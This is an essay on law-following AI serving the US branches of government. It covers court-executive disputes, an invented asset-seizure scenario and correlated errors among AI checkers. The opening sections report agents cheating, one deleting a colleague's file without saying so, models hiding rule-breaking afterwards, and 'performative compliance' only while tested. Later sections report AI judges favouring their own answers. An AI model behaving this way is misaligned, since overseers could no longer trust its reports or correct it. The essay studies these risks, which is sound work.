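All of these designs need a system that reliably follows rules, and current models vary greatly in how reliably they do so. Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

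OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's result suggests that good training can make cheating rare. A servant with the same rate would still cheat 8,000 times in a million similar situations. Its rate in routine government work might well be lower, since Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating.

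The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, for instance by doing something the instructions explicitly prohibited. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit it. AISI cautions that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive. The omission would matter more to Congress than the intention, because automatic reporting is useless if an agent leaves out the rules it broke.

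Spelling out the rules reduces cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises they were told to solve legitimately. A list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and for four models the instructions backfired.

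*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a company. Telling a model the penalty for breaking a legal rule could lead it to weigh the penalty against the benefit and break the rule, as a henchman would. Pressure from managers also caused many violations. That is a bad sign for government agencies, where most instructions come from a superior.

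Agents also do poorly on tests of compliance with specific laws. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), they complied with websites' bans on automated copying less than 5% of the time when their instructions did not mention the issue. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents harmless requests that they could fulfil in ways that broke EU law, and it also found that current training does not make agents reliably follow the law. Many people ignore website terms too, so the *ScrapeBench* result is weak evidence about whether a model would help to arrest a legislator.

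Few researchers have directly tested whether language models refuse unlawful military orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes one such test, which used targeting orders, and reports almost no other published tests against the laws of war. Even a model that refused openly unlawful orders might obey one that a president had disguised as a drill.

Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which a model recognises that it is being tested and obeys the law only until the test ends. If that happens, the approval tests that the four scholars want could approve a henchman. A superintelligence would probably understand the law better than current models do, but it would also be better at recognising a test.

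### Harm that the law allows

Even if engineers solved all this and the servant never broke a law, it could still exploit gaps in the law. O'Keefe has since acknowledged that the law always has gaps, that clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and that using them is legal by definition. For instance, an AI system could make selective enforcement easier by searching purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, all lawfully collected, for crimes by the president's opponents. Those opponents would struggle to prove in court that the government had singled them out.

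The servant could follow the law's purpose as well as its wording, but Hernandez Delgado argues that working out that purpose takes moral and social judgment. The servant would again be relying on values that somebody had chosen for it, which law-following was meant to avoid.

O'Keefe's plan for congressional approval is partly a response to such gaps. It would ban AI by default from the uses most open to abuse, such as domestic intelligence and prosecutions, and Congress would have to pass a law for each exception. The president would submit a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and the people allowed to use it. Congress could set the approval to expire after a fixed time, or to end automatically if the executive dropped a safeguard. O'Keefe compares this to a Senate confirmation hearing, where senators consider a nominee's character as well as formal qualifications.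 Legislators could likewise reject a system for reasons that nobody could have written into a rule beforehand.

Congress could also require the servant to disclose any gap it found in the law before using it. But a president who benefited from the gap could veto the bill to close it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. A better rule might forbid the servant to use a newly found gap until Congress had voted to allow it, though somebody would have to distinguish gaps from the ordinary freedom that the law leaves to the executive.

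### Obedience to bad laws

Some laws are unjust. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Some northern juries refused to convict people who helped escapees stay free. A law-following servant would have found the escapees and sent them back.

The four scholars recognise that a dictatorship could use a law-following system to watch and report dissidents. Ranking the branches' orders would not help there, because a ruler who controls every branch can make all of them give the same order. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports a related fault in current language models, which refuse to help users evade rules even when those rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

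Supporters can reply that human officials have enforced terrible laws too, and that the scholars' argument is about republics, where voters can change the law. Davidson would also let the servant use some wisdom in a crisis, considering the broad public interest as well as the letter of the law, which might have protected people escaping slavery. But a servant that may disobey bad laws needs a standard for deciding which laws are bad, and its developer would probably supply it.

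### A servant that acts as a judge

A servant that enforces the balance between the branches may end up with more power than any of them. Each time it refuses an order as illegal, it makes a legal ruling. Suppose the government gave it ten million orders a year and 1% were legally doubtful. The US Supreme Court hears about 60 cases a year, and courts could not answer 100,000 extra questions a year fast enough to keep up with the servant, so it would have to decide most of them itself. Officials would learn to write orders that the servant accepted, and for most purposes its interpretation would be the law.

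*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that properly working machines are "embodiments of law". If a single servant misread a rule, there would be no colleague to read it differently and expose the mistake, as there might be in an office of human officials.

Madison wanted no branch to have an overruling influence on the others. The servant is not a branch and has no ambition to extend its power, but it could stop all three branches. Whoever interprets and amends its rules could therefore stop them too. The president already has a claim to interpret those rules, since presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject an interpretation they considered wrong.

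Designers could limit the servant's power by letting it refuse only flagrant abuses, such as an order to arrest legislators before a vote. In doubtful cases it would obey the official in charge and tell Congress and the courts, which could reverse the action later. People would then still decide most legal questions, but citizens would have less protection from abuses that are hard to undo. The servant would also still have to act as a judge sometimes, because if a court and the president gave it conflicting orders that both looked valid, it would have to decide which one to disobey.

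## What happens when the branches give contradictory orders

A servant that gets opposite orders from a court and the president has to disobey one of them. American officials and soldiers have occasionally been in that position, and the law has never fully settled what they should do. *Executive Enforcement of Judicial Orders*, a history from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, notes that lawyers still debate whether a president has to enforce a final judgment. The question seldom comes up because, apart from a few famous disputes, officials obey nearly all judgments without anyone forcing them.

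### Five court orders and how presidents responded

In 1832 the Supreme Court ordered a Georgia court to reverse the conviction of Samuel Worcester, a missionary among the Cherokee whom the state had jailed for refusing to swear to obey its laws, and the Georgia court refused. President Andrew Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision was "still born" and could not make Georgia yield, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*. The remark about the chief justice that legend attributes to him, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it," seems to have first appeared in a book from 1864, almost twenty years after Jackson died. The law professor Steve Vladeck (2025) points out in *Bonus 129* that the remark would not have made sense anyway, because neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party to the case.

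Jackson therefore defied no order, but he did nothing to help the Court. Worcester went free in January 1833 because Jackson's administration urged Georgia to settle. The administration was in a dispute with South Carolina over tariffs and wanted to isolate that state. Georgia went on seizing Cherokee land under laws the Court had declared unconstitutional, and in 1838 the army forced the Cherokee out.

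In *Ex parte Merryman* (1861), the president himself resisted a court order. At the start of the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln let his commanders suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, along the route that troops took to Washington. Soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland farmer, on suspicion of helping to destroy railway bridges. Vladeck recounts in *65. Lincoln, Taney, and Ex parte Merryman* that Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered General George Cadwalader to bring Merryman to court. Cadwalader sent a colonel to read out a refusal. Taney then sent a US marshal to summon the general for contempt, but the marshal could not get into Fort McHenry. The marshal had the legal power to raise a posse, but Taney excused him from trying because the army was obviously stronger.

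Lincoln never appealed. He told Congress that the Constitution did not say who could suspend habeas corpus, and asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted to protect that one. Merryman went home on bond after two months and never stood trial. In 1863 Congress authorised the suspension, but required the executive to give the courts the names of its prisoners and to release any whom a grand jury had not indicted by the end of the court's term. Vladeck thinks it is still debatable whether Taney or Lincoln was right.

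Harry Truman obeyed a Supreme Court ruling that he believed endangered the war effort. In April 1952 he took over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, claiming the legal authority to do so. On 2 June the Court ruled in *Youngstown* that he had no such power. His officials still held the mills, but the same day he signed an order, printed in Time, directing his commerce secretary to give them back. The strike began at once. Eight days later, in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike*, Truman (1952) said that national security depended on steel and asked for a law that would let him take the mills again. The Senate refused by 47 votes to 32.

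In Little Rock in 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower used force on a court's behalf. Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas had sent the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School, despite a desegregation plan a federal court had approved. When the court ordered him to stop, he withdrew the Guard, but a mob took its place. Eisenhower, who had been reluctant to intervene, then sent the 101st Airborne Division to escort the students inside.

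A less famous sequel in Alabama is closer to the case of an obedient machine. In September 1963, Governor George Wallace ignored an order from five federal judges and had the Alabama National Guard surround schools to keep Black children out. President John F. Kennedy removed the Guard without sending the army, by taking command of it and ordering it to leave. The soldiers obeyed their new commander, though their views on segregation had probably not changed.

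In all these disputes, the court got its way only if the president helped it or chose to give in. People remember these disputes because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often presidents give in.

### Who enforces a federal judgment now

The United States Code's *Powers and duties* (2020) makes it the primary role of the US Marshals Service to "obey, execute, and enforce" the orders of the federal courts. But the service is part of the executive branch. The president appoints its director, and the Department of Justice's *United States Marshals Service* describes it as being under the authority and direction of the attorney general. Marshals also seize and manage property for the government, so in a dispute over seized assets, a judge might have to order them to return property they had seized on the attorney general's instructions.

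In May 2025 five Democratic senators introduced the *MARSHALS Act* (2025), a bill to move the U.S. Marshals Service into the judiciary. The chief justice would appoint its director, and a board made up of the chief justice and the courts' policymaking body could dismiss the director. The service would still help the Justice Department hunt for fugitives, but only if the attorney general asked and the director agreed.

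Sponsors of a Senate bill on judicial security feared that the White House could tell marshals to ignore a court order or stop protecting a judge, as Johnson (2025) reported in *Democrats seek to insulate security for judges from executive branch politics*. Judges rely for their safety on an executive branch that often has cases before them. No Republican sponsored the bill, and by December 2025 Congress had recorded no action on it or an identical House bill beyond sending each to a committee. *Growing judicial security risks deserve innovative solutions*, an October 2026 letter from the watchdog group CREW, makes a milder proposal to keep the marshals in the executive branch but add legal safeguards, a security office inside the judiciary and a separate inspector general. In 2025 CREW had acknowledged that the danger of a president forbidding marshals to enforce an order "has not arisen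 yet".

Moving the marshals would spare them from choosing between a judge and the attorney general, but it would not make the courts strong. The marshal at Fort McHenry obeyed the court, and it made no difference. Democracy Docket's *If the Marshals Go Rogue, Courts Have Other Ways* argues, however, that judges need not rely only on marshals to enforce civil contempt, which uses fines or jail to make someone comply. Criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience, is harder because the executive can in effect veto it.

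### The flights to El Salvador

The most serious recent dispute over compliance took place over a few hours on a Saturday evening in March 2025, when the government was about to deport Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, accusing them of belonging to a gang. Just Security's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry*, which is sharply critical of the government, gives a timeline. At a 17:00 hearing, Judge James Boasberg asked the government's lawyer whether deportations were imminent. The lawyer did not know, so the judge adjourned at 17:22 to let him find out. One plane left at 17:25 and another at 17:45.

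At about 18:45 the judge said that anyone in the air had to come back. His written order, forty minutes later, barred the government from removing the Venezuelans but did not mention planes. A career lawyer emailed the agencies to say that nobody should leave the planes, "to avoid contempt". According to Just Security, two of the Justice Department's most senior officials had the homeland security secretary advised that she could go ahead. Their theory was that the spoken order did not bind her and the written one did not forbid the transfer. The planes landed in El Salvador just after midnight, and the men spent four months in prison.

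About three weeks later the Supreme Court lifted the order because the Venezuelans had sued in the wrong court, though it agreed unanimously that they should have had a chance to challenge their removal. Boasberg still opened a contempt inquiry, because he reasoned that the later ruling did not excuse earlier disobedience. An appeals panel ended the inquiry two to one in April 2026, according to JURIST's *US appellate court ends contempt inquiry over migrant deportations* (2026). In June the full appeals court threw out the panel's ruling, as Eakin (2026) reported in *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*. The Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation* (2026) describes a hearing that September at which the government's lawyer called the inquiry "unlawful, unnecessary and futile" and many of the judges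 seemed unconvinced. The judges gave no date for a decision.

The government did all of this without a superintelligence. The planes took off during a break in a hearing, and a legal opinion recast apparent disobedience as a disagreement about what the order meant. A superintelligence would make both easier, because it could finish a large operation during the break and write a persuasive opinion while the judge was still speaking.

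### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. After a wave of cyberattacks on banks, the president declares an emergency and orders the government to seize the assets of 30,000 people and firms suspected of helping the attackers. Congress had heard about the plan and barred all spending on it in the last budget. The superintelligence makes 2,000 seizures an hour.

| Time on Monday | Event | Seizures finished if nobody stops them |
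|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The programme starts | 0 |
| 11:00 | A bakery owner finds the business account empty and sues | 4,000 |
| 16:00 | After a hearing, a judge halts all the seizures | 14,000 |
| 17:00 | The president orders them to continue, citing the emergency and a Justice Department opinion that the court lacks jurisdiction, the legal authority to hear the case | 16,000 |
| 18:00 | A congressional committee demands the logs | 18,000 |
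| Midnight | The programme ends | 30,000 |

### If everything answers to the president

Under a single line of command, the judge's order at 16:00 doesn't stop the seizures. The superintelligence only reports the order to the president, and by midnight the government has seized all 30,000 accounts. The president knows the count minute by minute, while the judge and the committee know only what the president chooses to tell them. The government's lawyer in court may know no more than the judge, as on the evening of the flights.

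The budget ban doesn't stop the seizures either, because the system that pays the bills also takes orders from the president. They stop only if the president decides to stop them, as Truman did. A president might well do so to avoid a scandal or a bad election. But Truman had openly taken over most of the country's steel mills, and some of the companies had sued him. A president who seizes 30,000 scattered accounts in a day may face much less pressure.

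Single command has an advantage if the emergency is real. If most of the suspects are guilty and are moving stolen money abroad, every hour of argument costs the victims money, and single command is the only one of the four designs that avoids this delay. But the president both decides whether the emergency is real and controls most of the evidence about it.

### If people carry out the seizures

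Suppose the superintelligence only draws up the list, and 100 officers each check and complete one seizure a day. When the judge rules at 16:00, they have completed fewer than 100 seizures. The officers know about the seizures before Congress or the court does, and some may tell others. The first person to obey the judge's order would probably be an officer who hears about it on the radio and puts the next file aside.

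If 30 of the 100 officers refuse to go on and an appeal takes ten working days, the others seize another 700 accounts in that time, instead of the 1,000 that all 100 would have seized. The refusals protect 300 people, but the officers' slowness protects about 29,000. Slowness protects people even if every officer is loyal to the president, but it would be the first protection lost if the president gave the officers better software.

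Refusal achieves less here than it did in South Korea in 2024, where a few people could spoil the whole plan by stalling. The seizures are separate, so an officer who refuses protects only the accounts assigned to them, and a manager can give those files to someone more willing. The legal opinion also reassures unsure officers. In March 2025, a career lawyer's written warning did not bring back the planes when the people in charge had a contrary opinion.

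### If each branch has its own instance

Under separate command, Congress and the court would quickly find out what was happening if the law let their instances read the executive's logs and the executive didn't block them. At 17:01 the court's instance would tell the judge that the seizures had continued despite the order. On the evening of the flights, an instance with this access could have told Judge Boasberg at 17:25 that a plane had just left. The committee's instance would get the logs as soon as the chair asked for them, match them against the budget ban, and draft a resolution condemning the president.

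The executive's instance carries on, because it takes orders only from the president and it alone can operate the payment system. The judge can hold an official in contempt, but the marshals who would make the arrest answer to the attorney general. The judge can also fine the agency, but the executive's instance would have to pay the fine. Congress has already used its power over spending, and the president has ignored the ban. Congress could impeach the president, but that would take weeks, and conviction would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. At midnight, all three branches know that the government has seized 30,000 accounts, but this design has not given them the means to act on what they know.

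The knowledge is still useful because it gives the court an exact list of the people to compensate and voters a reliable account of what happened. The judge can also bypass the executive. The court's instance could send the order to every bank in the country within a minute, and the banks' own lawyers would worry about customers suing for having their money given away illegally. Some seizures might stop if the government needs a bank's cooperation to take the money, but a bank can't help once the money is in a government account.

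If the judges' instance had its own access to the payment system, the two instances would keep returning and retaking the baker's money unless somebody programmed the system with a rule about whose command counts. Separate command therefore seems to need at least one shared rule, at the point where an order becomes an action.

Moving the marshals to the judiciary would not avoid this problem. Marshals loyal to the court could arrest an official, but they couldn't reverse a bank transfer without access to the system that made it. If they went to the data centre to shut that system down, they might find soldiers at the gate, as the marshal did at Fort McHenry.

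### If one servant follows shared rules

A single superintelligence with shared rules has the knowledge and controls the payment system. It can stop the seizures within a second, refuse the president's counter-order and send the committee its logs. Whether it does depends on the rule that ranks the conflicting orders. In the hypothetical case, three plausible rules lead to three very different outcomes.

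| Rule that settles the conflict | Who prevails | Accounts seized |
|---|---|---|
| The servant may do nothing for which Congress has refused money | Congress | 0 |
| A court's order stands until a higher court lifts it | The judge | 14,000 |
| The president's reading of the law binds the servant | The president | 30,000 |

The superintelligence carries out the orders of whichever branch the rule favours without hesitation. Under the last rule, the result is the same as under single command, although the government could truthfully say that the superintelligence follows the law. An office in the Justice Department issues legal opinions that guide the rest of the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether that office needs reform so that it cannot issue biased opinions approving harmful uses of AI.

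A rule that favours Congress has a gap too. The president's lawyers could argue that the servant was running anyway, so 30,000 seizures cost practically nothing and Congress had no spending to forbid. Congress's control over money has restrained presidents partly because every government programme needed paid staff. If extra work by the servant is nearly free, Congress may have to forbid the act itself, and the president can veto an ordinary law that does so.

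The legal opinion creates a problem for the rule that favours the court, because the president claims that this court has no jurisdiction and that its order is therefore invalid. If the servant must obey only valid orders, it has to decide whether the court has jurisdiction, and the judge's power then depends on that decision. Referring the question to a court doesn't help much, since the president denies that this court may answer it.

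American law has a partial solution. In a 1947 case against the United Mine Workers, the Supreme Court held that people generally have to obey a court's order while the court works out whether it has jurisdiction. Designers could give the superintelligence the same rule. In the case over the flights, the Supreme Court later agreed with the government that the suit had been brought in the wrong court. Without that rule, a superintelligence that decided jurisdiction for itself might have been right about jurisdiction and still delivered the men to prison without a hearing.

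Obeying the judge first can do harm. If the attackers are real, a mistaken judge in one city could give them the whole night to empty the remaining 16,000 accounts. In 1861, a servant following this rule would have brought Merryman to court while Washington was in danger and Congress was out of session. In 1963, the same rule would have sent the Alabama National Guard home from the schools without Kennedy's intervention. People who like the result in Alabama may dislike it in Merryman's case, but the same rule has to apply to both.

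People have usually avoided choosing a rule for which branch prevails. Georgia pardoned Worcester, Lincoln's government released Merryman to the civil authorities, and Congress passed a compromise two years later. None of this settled whether a president must enforce a court's judgment, and the country has managed without an answer. A superintelligence that serves every branch can't leave the question open, because it must either make the next transfer or not. Its builders could tell it to stop whenever two branches disagree, but then any judge could halt any government action by issuing an order, which would in effect favour whoever wants the government to do nothing.

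### Giving a court time to act

Even if the servant obeys the judge instantly, 14,000 people have already lost their money, because it seizes 2,000 accounts an hour and seven hours pass between the first seizure and the order. A quicker court helps a little. If the judge had ruled at 14:00, the government would have seized 4,000 fewer accounts. The court's own instance could shorten the preparation, but a fair hearing still means listening to both sides, and a judge who skipped that would mostly be guessing. If the servant were ten times as fast, it would finish all 30,000 seizures in an hour and a half, before the baker sued.

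A waiting period works better because it doesn't depend on how fast the servant is. If the law required 24 hours' notice before each seizure, the judge's order would come before the first one, whether the servant could make 2,000 an hour or two million. But notice also gives the guilty 24 hours to hide their money. The usual compromise is to freeze an account immediately and take the money later. A freeze is easier to undo than a seizure, but it can still do lasting harm. If the bakery can't pay its staff on Friday, some of them may leave, and unfreezing the account the following week won't fix that. The law could let businesses with frozen accounts keep paying wages.

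Congress could also borrow from bankruptcy law, under which filing a petition automatically stops most creditors from collecting debts. A similar rule could pause all seizures of the same kind as soon as one owner sued. In the invented case, this would stop the programme at 11:00, after it had seized 4,000 accounts. Attackers would soon learn to file suits too, so the pause would have to be short, perhaps a day or two, unless a judge extended it.

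If a court order comes too late to protect someone, the only remedy left is compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should create a right to sue the federal government for damages when its AI violates someone's rights. Under such a law, the baker could eventually recover the lost money. The law would help the men on the planes less, and it would not restrain a president much, since taxpayers would pay the damages.

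### How researchers could test this

Simulated constitutional disputes could settle some of these points. Researchers could give a model control of a mock payment system with 30,000 fictional accounts and ask former judges, agency lawyers and congressional staff to play the branches. They would randomly assign teams to the four designs. The emergency would be genuine in some rounds and exaggerated by the president in others. The researchers would count the wrongful seizures that went through and the justified ones that somebody blocked, and record when each branch learned that the seizures were continuing.

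If this argument is right, teams with separate instances will learn the facts within minutes but stop only a few more seizures than teams under single command. If the teams with separate instances stop nearly as many as teams with shared rules, publicity and the banks' reluctance do more to prevent seizures than the hypothetical case suggests. Under shared rules, changing one line in the ranking of orders should affect the result more than replacing the players would.

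A cheaper test needs no human players and would work with current models. Researchers could tell a model to obey court orders, then show it a disguised version of the dispute over the flights, with a spoken order, a narrower written one, and a well-written legal opinion arguing that only the written order counts. They could repeat this thousands of times with stronger and weaker opinions and see how often the model goes ahead despite the spoken order. If a clever memo can usually persuade the model, the rule favouring courts would have little effect in practice.

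Neither test would show what a real president would do, because the players would not risk losing an election or going to prison. Truman's decision to hand back the mills depended on what he thought he owed the Court and what he expected to happen if he refused.

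## Whether instances of the same system can check one another

In the invented case, the court's instance noticed within a minute that the seizures were continuing, because the executive's log listed them all. Most abuses are harder to see. Suppose the president had ordered only ten seizures, all from political critics, and the executive's instance had written a plausible reason for suspicion in each file. The court's instance would have to judge those files, and it might find them convincing if it had the same weights as the instance that wrote them.

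The court's instance could fail to check another instance in two ways. It might make the same mistake as the other instance, or it might recognise the abuse and not report it because it was not loyal to the court. Discussions of AI oversight often treat these as one problem, but they need different remedies. Perfect obedience would prevent disloyalty but not shared mistakes, since two copies could serve rival branches faithfully and still overlook the same false suspicion. Disloyalty is also possible between unrelated models, which could spot every false suspicion and cooperate to hide them all.

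### What a second checker is worth

Suppose the instances of Congress and the courts both review the executive's decisions, and each misses an abuse with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*². But two checkers may tend to fail on the same cases, which is called correlated failure. The probability that both miss is then

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. The formula follows from what a correlation is. Two checkers that always failed together would both miss with probability *p*, which is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*), more than if they were independent. The correlation measures how far along that gap the real pair lies, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for checkers that always fail together.

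If *p* is 5%, both checkers miss an abuse 0.25% of the time when *r* is 0 and about 3.1% when *r* is 0.6. The table applies the formula to 10,000 abuses, of which the first checker misses 500.

| Correlation | Abuses that both miss | Abuses that only the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 475 |
| 0.3 | 168 | 332 |
| 0.6 | 310 | 190 |
| 0.9 | 453 | 47 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 |

If two checkers' errors have correlation *r*, the second checker always adds 1 − *r* of the benefit an independent one would add, so at a correlation of 0.6 it adds 40% of that benefit.

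The value of a third checker depends on how often all three fail together, which the correlation between pairs does not fully determine. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a common-factor model, in which each AI model's errors depend partly on a hidden factor that affects them all and partly on chance. Under that model, if every pair has a correlation of 0.6, all three checkers miss about 240 of the 10,000 abuses, and the third catches about 70 that the other two missed. If their errors were independent, all three would miss about one.

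A superintelligence would presumably miss far less than 5% of abuses, but a second instance would still add much less protection than an independent checker. Suppose each instance misses one abuse in a thousand. Out of a million abuses, two independent instances would both miss about one, while two with a correlation of 0.6 would both miss about 600. Better instances would miss fewer abuses, but at that correlation the second would still catch only about 40% of those the first missed.

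A weaker checker can therefore be the better choice. If Congress chose a model that misses 10% of abuses but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of the court's model, the two would both miss about 181 abuses in 10,000. If it chose a model as accurate as the court's but with a correlation of 0.6, they would both miss about 310.

### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make software safer, they sometimes had several teams write the same program separately, ran all the versions and took the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

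Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it counted as finished. In a million further tests, six versions never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But on 1,255 of those tests, two or more versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such tests. One version from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a version from California failed all of those too.

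Some of the shared faults were ordinary misunderstandings of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. They hadn't copied one another, but some parts of the problem were easy for everybody to get wrong. Separate readers of a statute can also make the same mistake if its natural reading is not the correct one.

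Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Among the 349 models this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 71 models it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

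These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They are not values of *r*, which depends on how often both are wrong. They still matter for oversight, because an official who sees two instances give different answers can tell that something needs checking, but the same wrong answer from both looks like confirmation.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, comes closer to the formula. It found a correlation of about 0.91 between the errors in two answers from the same small model, and about 0.59 between those of different models. Averaging the answers of *N* models whose errors have correlation *r* is as good as averaging *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Thirty different models were therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and thirty answers from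 one model would be equivalent to about 1.1. Missing an abuse is a different kind of error from a bad estimate, and large models may behave differently. If the same correlations did apply to missed abuses, using a copy of the first checker as the second would leave about 450 of the 10,000 abuses undetected, and using a different model would leave about 310.

Evidence suggests that better models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were, and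 harder questions explained little of the trend. They worry that people will rely more on AI oversight as errors get harder to find, while the overseers are becoming more similar.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and a trend among those models may not continue up to superintelligence. Instances of a system that made almost no mistakes on such questions would have few to share. But the remaining mistakes would be the hardest to avoid, and Knight and Leveson's students show that even careful people working independently can share such mistakes.

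The legal evidence suggests that several checkers could be more useful if someone reviewed their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of the lone correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

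The branches should therefore not settle the legality of a seizure by a vote among their instances. One objection should be enough to require a person to review the file. Madison's structure already works roughly like this, since a court can strike down a law that both Congress and the president support. This rule would produce more false alarms, and somebody would have to be able to recognise when a lone objecting instance is right.

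### Whether different suppliers help

Buying each branch's model from a different company helps reduce shared errors. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on errors by about seven percentage points in their larger dataset and about two in the smaller one. Sharing a basic design added about eight points in the larger dataset. But models with different suppliers and designs still agreed on far more wrong answers than chance would produce. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than any others.

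*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that build and test software, explains that having different suppliers is weak evidence that two models are independent, because companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It cites a finding that combining models raised reliability by less than half of what would be expected if they were independent, and that the gain depended heavily on which models were combined. A government would therefore have to measure the correlation between the two specific models it planned to buy.

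Even when the correlation between pairs of checkers is low, all of them may fail together more often than that correlation would suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found 16 of 480 questions in one set, and six of 200 in a harder set, that all 15 leading models got wrong, or about 3% of each. That was far more than the correlations between pairs predicted, and the gap remained when the pool had only one model from each supplier. With only 22 such questions, the rate is uncertain, and some of them may have had the wrong official answer. If the pattern holds for abuses, the common-factor estimate that three checkers would miss 240 in 10,000 is too low.

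Shared errors also harm people who appeal. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used AI to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. Even when all 20 firms chose their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were no doubt poor candidates. But a woman whose account the executive's instance has wrongly frozen could face the same problem if she complains to the agency, then to a committee and then to a court, and the instance at each one tells her why the freeze is justified.

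Using different models does not help if they all read the same false record. If the executive's instance invents a suspicious transfer and enters it in the log, three unrelated models may all conclude that freezing the account was lawful, which would be correct if the record were true. Congress and the courts need evidence that the executive's system did not write, such as the bank's own statements or testimony from the account holder. Such evidence might improve their oversight more than a third supplier would.

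### Going easy on familiar work

A checker may also approve another instance's work because it resembles the checker's own. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers were correct, without showing them the official solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a bigger Llama model's. The smaller Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41% against 51%.

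Newer models favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written which. A model that writes good answers should rank them highly, so the study compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other models' rankings of the same answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The difference was almost three places for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and only a third of a place for the smaller of two Qwen models.

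Revealing the models' names slightly weakened the bias, so the judges were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Hiding a report's authorship from Congress's instance would therefore do little good. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study by Ansari and colleagues shows that the judges' disagreements were self-serving, but not which judge was right.

A judge can also be biased against its own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models for bias in either direction, using pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. More capable models were not reliably fairer, and several of the best could tell good answers from bad ones but still clearly favoured their own. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, cut the bias by 31.5% on average,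 so a committee could get a somewhat less biased review just by changing the judge's instructions.

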